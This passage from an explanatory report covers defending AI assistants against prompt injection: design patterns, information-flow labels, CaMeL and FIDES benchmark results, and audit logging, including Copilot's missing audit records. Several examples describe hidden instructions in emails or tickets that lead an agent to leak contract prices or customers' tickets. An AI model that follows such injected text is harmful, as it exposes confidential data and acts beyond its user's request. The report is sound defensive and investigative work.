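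The code interpreter flaw in ReLeak brings the number of published failures of Microsoft's sandboxes in 2026 to three. Security firms found all three, but most developers of MCP servers have fewer staff than Microsoft to secure a sandbox, so a company probably shouldn't make one its only barrier.

### Where servers run and which tools share a session

Slackbot connects only to remote MCP servers so that none runs on an employee's device, while the NSA prefers local servers to keep private data from leaking. A company can reduce both risks by running the server on a separate machine in its own network. Anthropic is previewing "tunnels" that let Claude use such a server without exposing it to the public internet. The server's results still leave the company's network, though, because they go to Claude.

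The NSA also recommends grouping tools and models by the sensitivity of their data. Tools for public information can share a group, but a company should keep tools that handle health or financial records separate and control access to them. Joan might then have one assistant that searches the web and another that reads contracts but can't reach the web. To compare a rival's published price with her own contract, she would have to copy that price into the second assistant herself.

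A less rigid approach lets a session start with all its tools and restricts it only when it is about to meet all three conditions for data theft. Under Microsoft's version of this rule, an agent that has read both untrusted text and private data can't post to a public channel. The rule would have stopped the leak in the GitHub demonstration. A session that used only public repositories, or only private ones, could continue uninterrupted.

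If Joan's assistant reads a customer's ticket and then a contract, it can no longer email outsiders during that session. Most of her work involves both, so this restriction would often affect her.

### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so they describe six design patterns for agents with narrower abilities.

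| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
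| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second model without tools reads the untrusted text | Falsify the second model's output |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Falsify data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

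Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that an assistant that handles email and calendars would lose little usefulness by planning first, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what an email contains. For Joan's question about Carrow Hospital, the assistant can decide before opening anything that it will search her mail, read the contract and write an answer.

But a fixed plan doesn't protect the content of each action. Suppose Joan asks the assistant to send a supplier the information requested in its last email. Hostile text in that email can't add a new action to the plan, but it could lead the assistant to look up something confidential and include it in the reply. To prevent this, the software has to track where each piece of data came from and who may see it.

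### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is a technique from the 1970s that keeps track of exactly this. As Microsoft explains it, it has three steps:

1. **Label the data.** Each piece of data gets a label for its origin, trusted or untrusted, and another for its confidentiality, such as a list of the people who may read it.
2. **Carry the labels along.** Anything made from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. If one source is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read every source may read the result.
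3. **Check before acting.** Before each tool call, software outside the model compares the labels with a fixed rule, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

For the second step, suppose Joan, Piet and Amara may read one document, and Piet, Amara and Lev may read another. Only Piet and Amara may read a summary of both, since {Joan, Piet, Amara} ∩ {Piet, Amara, Lev} = {Piet, Amara}.

For the third step, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two basic rules. The first lets the assistant take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced that action, which is meant to stop hostile text from steering the assistant. The second lets data with permitted readers *S* go to recipients *R* only if every recipient is a permitted reader (*R* ⊆ *S*), which limits what can leak if something steers the assistant anyway.

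The second rule also catches ordinary mistakes. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another, from Marco, asks for those figures, which he isn't allowed to see yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking.

Suppose Joan asks her assistant to summarize a supplier's latest email and add the summary to ticket 318 as an internal note. The email contains a hidden request to send Carrow Hospital's contract prices to an outside address.

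Joan's request is trusted. Her company labels the email as untrusted and as readable by the service team and the supplier. Only Joan's accounts team can read the contract, and only the service team can read the internal notes.

In a simple design, the model that plans the work also reads the email. The software then treats everything the model proposes as untrusted, because the email might have influenced it. Under both rules, the software would stop the message with the contract prices, but it would also stop the ticket update that Joan requested.

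FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by hiding the email from the planning model. The software stores the email under a name such as "email-1", and the planning model sees only the name. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarize "email-1", and then instructs the software to add the summary to ticket 318. The action and the ticket number both come from Joan. The summary is still untrusted, so her company's rule has to permit untrusted text in internal notes.

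| Proposed call | If the planning model reads the email | If the email stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the supplier's email | Allowed | Allowed |
| Add the summary to ticket 318 | Stopped, because the email may have influenced the choice | Allowed, because the choice came from Joan |
| Send contract prices to the outside address | Stopped by both rules | The model never sees the hidden request, and the second rule would stop the call anyway |

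The summary could still be wrong. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text could, for example, cause the second model to write an empty summary. A coworker's assistant might also read the note later, so the ticket system needs to keep the note's untrusted label.

Sometimes the planning model needs information from the email. Joan might ask the assistant to mark the ticket "part on its way" if the supplier has shipped the part. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which is one bit of information. A dishonest supplier could cause a wrong answer, but one bit can't carry an instruction to send out the contract. A choice among eight options would carry at most three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), while free text has no such limit.

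### What CaMeL and FIDES achieved in tests

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and other researchers published in 2025, fixes a weakness in the dual LLM pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the weakness with a user who wants to send a document to Bob, whose address is in meeting notes. The second model has to find the address, so hostile text in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead.

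CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which sources. A company can then set a rule that mail goes only to trusted recipients unless the user approves.

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a collection of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, along with attacks. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks under its strict policy. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun with an adapted version of the released software, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) when nobody was attacking it. The adaptation may explain some of the difference, so neither figure is an exact guide to what a company should expect.

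Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent on the same collection. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed with GPT-4o when there were no attacks. "Checks" are the fixed rules on tool calls. The average weights the four settings equally.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
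| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Without checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against the basic agent and 21 times against FIDES, so hiding text from the planning model isn't enough without the rules. With checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that the rules permitted.

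With GPT-4o and the checks on, FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, reduced the loss. For example, it raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest and report a drop of only 6.3% with o1, but that figure compares the two agents with the checks off.

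The perfect security result also depended on correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't provide labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of its attacks used. The test therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not how often a real company would get them right.

CaMeL also needs more computation than an undefended agent. On the median AgentDojo task, it used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that this kind of overhead makes information-flow control less practical for agents that must respond quickly.

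Newer models have made AgentDojo's original attacks less informative. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a selection of these attacks all failed against a recent model, even without a defence. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which scored 27.5% for usefulness. One filter allowed 7.5% of attacks but scored 90% for usefulness.

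All the reported percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and the filter three. That difference is too small to rank them on security, but the difference in usefulness is large. Joan's company might reasonably prefer the filter for everyday questions and CaMeL for payments, where a single failure could be expensive.

### Successors and first products

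Several 2026 projects try to keep CaMeL's guarantees while loosening its restrictions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a single model works step by step and a programming language's type checks control the flow of data. The system was about as useful as CaMeL. One attack was counted as a success, but the agent had only quoted a hotel review that the user was allowed to see.

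Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

Isolation can also fail when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a group of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. Text that the first agent labels as untrusted can lose that label when it reaches the second agent as part of its instructions. The paper's solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

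In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The strongest models lost a modest amount of usefulness. The step from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, but it matters to a company whose assistant delegates work to outside agents, because an attacker who knows about the remaining gap would target it.

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Developers can choose whether a rule violation blocks the call or prompts the user for approval.

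Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server and experimental checks to GitHub's command-line programming assistant. For other MCP servers, Microsoft offers a gateway that attaches labels to their results. Someone still has to write the labelling instructions and choose a policy for each tool. Microsoft plans to propose adding labels to MCP, which would let Joan's assistant receive them directly from the ticket system. Until then, she gets this protection only if the people who build her assistant add it.

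### Missing labels, necessary instructions and permitted recipients

Microsoft's toolkit treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. If the developers forgot to label Joan's ticket tool, the toolkit would treat hostile tickets as trusted and confidential tickets as public. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. *APPA* (2026) is more cautious and records which sources have unknown labels.

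Labels can also be wrong. GitHub's MCP server marks the contents of private repositories as trusted, so a customer's hostile message would presumably count as trusted once an employee had pasted it into one. A company could use its existing access lists as confidentiality labels, but anything already shared too widely would then get the wrong label. For example, a payroll folder accidentally opened to all staff would be labeled as readable by all staff.

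Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES doesn't address tool poisoning. A company would still need to check descriptions and notice when they change.

Correct labels can spread too far. Suppose one passage in ten comes from outside Joan's company and her assistant reads 20 passages to answer a question. If the passages are independent, at least one will be untrusted 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). In the simple design, a single untrusted passage restricts everything the assistant does next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. *Sightline* (2026) reduces it by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call. No attack got past an integrity rule in its tests, but the estimate adds another possible source of error.

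Some tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in untrusted text, such as reading a file and doing what it says. About 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks were of this kind, compared with 5% of its office tasks, and FIDES blocked most of these banking tasks, as intended. Joan's work is probably closer to the office tasks, but "do what the hospital asks in its last message" also depends on untrusted text. She would have to approve the resulting actions herself, and if this happened often, she might stop reading the approval requests.

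Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and states that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

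The guarantees cover only direct flows of data. If an assistant contacts a supplier only when a contract contains a certain clause, an observer could learn something about the contract from the contact. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter rule would block most useful work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal analysis, reports further gaps in CaMeL's defences.

Finally, a permitted recipient can receive more than anyone intended. In Microsoft's account of the finance department, the approved outside server would probably have counted as a permitted reader of supplier invoices. A rule that checks only who may read the data would then have let the agent send all 30 invoices. To prevent that, the company would also need to limit how much the agent can send for each request.

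## Can a company find out afterwards what an assistant did?

In Microsoft's account of the finance department, the analyst saw no sign that the agent had sent invoice data to an outside server. To discover this later, the company would need an audit log, a record of who or what took each action, when, and on which data. A good log can show which account the agent used and what it opened and sent, but is much less useful for finding out why the agent did it.

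### What a record should contain

Joan's misled reporting agent, which copied another hospital's tickets into its reply to a customer, is a useful test case.

The NSA advises companies to log every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. It can show whether a stored copy has changed, but nobody can recover the text from it. An investigator would also want to know what the agent had read and whether anyone approved the call. A full record of the reply might look like this:

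| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:42:17 |
| Person | Joan Pettifer, signed in through the identity provider |
| Agent | Reporting agent, version 3.1, outside supplier |
| Tool | "Reply to customer", on the ticket server |
| Parameters | Ticket 512, with the full text of the reply |
| Data read earlier in the task | Ticket 512 and four tickets from Carrow Hospital |
| Approval | None requested; Joan chose "always allow" on 4 November |
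| Result | Reply sent |
| Trace identifier | The same value as on the agent's other calls for this task |

From this, the company can tell which customer received the data and whose tickets it came from, so it can warn Carrow Hospital the same day. It can also see that Joan had no chance to stop the reply.

The record doesn't show whether Joan wanted the reply, so the investigator needs her original request. If she asked at 09:41 for a summary of last month's freezer faults, she almost certainly didn't ask the agent to write to a customer. The record also can't show what the customer did with the tickets.

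If 500 employees' assistants each make 200 tool calls a day, the log grows by 100,000 records a day, too many for anyone to read. The NSA therefore recommends sending the records to the company's existing security monitoring, which can flag unexpected calls. A rule that flags one call in 10,000 would produce ten alerts a day, few enough to review. But a misled agent often makes calls that look like ordinary work, and the rule would miss many of those.

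### What suppliers record today

Many MCP implementations keep no logs or "only minimal operational metadata", according to the NSA. The agency blames the specification, which gives basic guidance on logging and leaves the rest to developers. From such metadata, Joan's IT department might learn that the ticket server handled a call at 09:42, but not what the agent sent or to whom.

In a description written for prospective buyers, Slack promises a log entry for every AI action, with the acting user, the action and "the relevant context". The logs also cover outside agents that read Slack data or act in Slack through MCP, and customers can export the exact prompts their teams type. Slack doesn't define "relevant context" there, so a company should ask for a sample record before buying.

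Microsoft publishes a list of the main fields in its Copilot audit records. Each record identifies the user, the time, the application and any agent involved. It also lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed, with their sensitivity labels. For each item, it shows whether Copilot read or changed it, whether a policy blocked it, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it. The list has no field for the user's approval of an action, and the records identify prompts and answers by number without including their text.

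Microsoft includes these records in its standard auditing. For AI applications from other suppliers, it charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days. Auditing is off by default for several small-business licences (Bertram, 2026, *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*), and a small firm could easily discover this only after an incident.

### The missing Copilot records of 2025

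On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarized a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Korman reports in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that this could happen by accident during ordinary use. A dishonest employee about to leave for a rival, whose activity the company would want to check, could also have exploited it to read files unnoticed.

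Korman reported the fault immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full repair for 17 August. It rated the fault "important", a level below "critical", and told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers.

Microsoft also declined to give the fault a number in the public catalogue of security flaws. It said first that customers didn't have to install anything, and then that the fault wasn't critical. The second explanation fits its treatment of SearchLeak, which it rated critical and did list. But a repair can't restore missing records, so even though customers had nothing to install, anyone who had relied on the log in an investigation or a lawsuit needed to know that it might be incomplete.

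The gap may have lasted more than a year. According to heise's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury of Zenity had already described the problem at a security conference in August 2024. The fault left information out of the logs but didn't replace it with anything false, so the article's headline, which says that Copilot "falsified" the logs, is too strong.

Pistachio was developing a feature that uses these logs, so it had a commercial interest in them. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, describes an independent test that supports Pistachio's account of the repair. The test found that Copilot's audit record now listed the files it had used. Nobody has published a count of the missing records. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that there were no reports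 of direct harm. The lack of reports is less reassuring than usual because the fault removed the evidence that would have revealed any harm.

A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that some administrative changes to agents left no record in August and September 2025. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October. Datadog, which sells log monitoring, later found that some of the changes still weren't being logged consistently, but Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem.

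Korman and Datadog both found gaps by performing an action and then checking whether it was recorded, a test any customer can run. Bertram recommends sending Copilot a harmless prompt that contains a unique marker, then searching for it. Records can arrive late, so Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that they were missing. A test like this only covers the actions someone thinks to try, but a company could repeat it every month with little effort.

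### Following one request across several systems

MCP has its own logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to the client. The maintainers deprecated it in the July 2026 specification, so it still works but new software shouldn't use it. They can't remove it from any version released before 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol. The release planned for March 2027 should therefore still include it.

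In their proposal, the Model Context Protocol maintainers argue that mature logging tools already do the job better and that the protocol's logging feature added work for every client and server. Investigators lose little from the change, because each server controlled which messages it sent, and a malicious server could have left out any evidence of what it did.

The Model Context Protocol's logging feature is deprecated, and "nothing in-protocol replaces it", according to the protocol's *Deprecated features*, part of the documentation for the Python software kit. Local servers can instead write their messages to the error output of the computer they run on. For structured records, the maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Whoever builds or runs a server has to decide what to record, where to store it, how long to keep it and how to stop anyone from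 altering it.

The same specification makes it easier to connect records from different systems, because it fixes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers. The first program attaches an identifier to a request, and later programs pass it on. Suppose Joan asks when a hospital's spare part will arrive. Her assistant attaches an identifier and calls the ticket server, which passes the identifier on when it asks the shipping company for a delivery date. If all three record it, an investigator can link the steps into a single sequence. Several software kits already passed on such identifiers, according to Model Context Protocol, but shared names let investigators match records from different suppliers.

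Keeping the records is still optional. The Ruby kit passes the identifiers through but leaves the developer to connect them to a monitoring system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. Kludex (2026), who added tracing to the Python kit, says it records nothing until the operator configures it. By default, the client and the server produce separate traces (Langfuse, *MCP Tracing*).

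Monitoring tools also often keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample is enough to find a slow server, but it may leave out the one call in 100,000 that went wrong, which auditors need to see.

Even with perfect tracing, Joan's company would have a record of only its own part of the sequence. The ticket system's supplier would have the record of what its server did, and the shipping company would have its own. Joan's company could require both to keep their logs and hand them over after an incident, but only by putting that in the contracts beforehand. A dishonest supplier could still alter its records.

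### Was it Joan or her assistant?

Slackbot makes its MCP calls as the signed-in employee, so the ticket system's log may show "Joan Pettifer replied to ticket 512" whether she or a misled assistant wrote the reply. If the assistant wrote it, she could face a disciplinary hearing over a message she never saw, because the log appears to prove she sent it.

When Copilot opens a file for a user, Microsoft's log contains a Copilot record instead of the ordinary record of a user opening a file. Korman considers this correct, since the user didn't open the file directly. But an investigator has to know about it, because if the company searched only the ordinary file records after Piet resigned, it would miss everything he had read through Copilot.

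In a shared Slack channel, Claude Tag uses its own accounts, so a connected service's records would presumably list Claude, not the person who made the request, as the user. To identify that person, the company would have to match those records with the Slack conversation.

Finding out which text prompted a call is harder. If the agent had 20 passages in its context when it replied to ticket 512, a list of the data it read leaves the investigator with 20 possible sources. Microsoft's injection flag could narrow these down, but only if Microsoft detected the attack. Its protection against injected instructions stopped none of the ReLeak attacks, so the flag may well have been missing in those cases.

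The investigator could rerun the task and remove one passage at a time. But if the model follows the hostile text only one time in ten, the investigator would need 29 runs with all the passages in place for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). The company would also need the full text of every passage as it was that morning. File names and hashes aren't enough, because somebody may have edited or deleted a file since. If the investigator gives the stored text to another AI system to analyse, the hostile instructions reach that system too.

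Even a complete log of tool calls would miss thefts that don't involve one. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser loaded an image. Copilot's list of accessed emails might still have included the attacker's message. A company that learned the attacker's address could then have searched for that message.

### Private words in the log

Investigators would like to keep every prompt, but employees type things into an assistant that they wouldn't want the IT department to read. An employee might ask for help writing a message about sick leave, or ask whether the company can make her redundant while she is pregnant.

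Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that showing such text in a general audit log would be "a major privacy violation". It would also be a security risk, because an attacker who stole one administrator's account could read everyone's questions and learn what the company was working on. The argument is a little more convincing because Splunk sells log analysis software and might be expected to want more data in the logs.

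Microsoft stores the text separately from the audit record, and according to Bertram, an investigator needs an extra permission to read it. The tools for reading it are in Purview, Microsoft's system for compliance and data protection. Redmond (2026) reports in *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* that Microsoft now also records who opens those tools, so if an administrator browses colleagues' conversations out of curiosity, there should at least be a record that they opened the tool. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the text sent to the model is recorded only if the operator chooses to record it. This default protects Joan's privacy, but it also leaves out what an investigator would need to trace a hostile passage.

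Deciding how long to keep records is just as difficult. Cato published ReLeak on 3 December 2026. A company that kept its Copilot records for 180 days could have looked back only to 6 June, so it could not have checked whether a criminal had found the same flaws in the spring.

Old records also create legal work. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit could demand files as possibly relevant if the records show that Copilot opened them. This could happen even if Copilot only opened them briefly while answering a question.

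As a compromise, a company could keep the record of who did what and when for a year or more, but delete the text of prompts and answers after a few months unless an investigation or court case requires it. Microsoft is making it easier to set separate retention periods. According to Redmond (2026), in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*, it is separating the rules for Copilot conversations from those for Teams, its chat application, and extending the Copilot rules to what Copilot remembers about a user. Because staff can't be careful about a log they don't know exists, the company should also tell them what it keeps and who can read it.

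### Finding servers that nobody approved

A company can't collect logs from an MCP server it doesn't know about. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of every agent and tool in use, with each one's version, update history and known security problems. When researchers exposed the fake Postmark package, a company with such an inventory could have checked within minutes whether it was affected, instead of having to ask every team that builds software.

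The NSA also advises companies to scan their networks regularly for MCP servers. A scan can find servers that require no login, run outdated versions, lack approval or have unrestricted internet connections. Servers can change ports (the numbered entry points where a computer accepts connections), so the agency suggests comparing each scan with earlier ones.

Network scans can miss local servers, which often exchange messages directly with an AI application on the same laptop, without opening a port that a scan could find. They can also miss suppliers' remote servers, which aren't on the company's network. To find local servers, the IT department has to check the software and settings on employees' computers. It can look for remote servers in its records of outgoing connections, but if a cloud assistant contacts the server from its own supplier's machines, the connection may not appear there.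 The identity provider keeps a central record of connections approved through it, but the company already knows about those.

The NSA doesn't estimate how many unapproved servers a typical company has. Inventories wouldn't show the number either, because they leave out servers that nobody reported.
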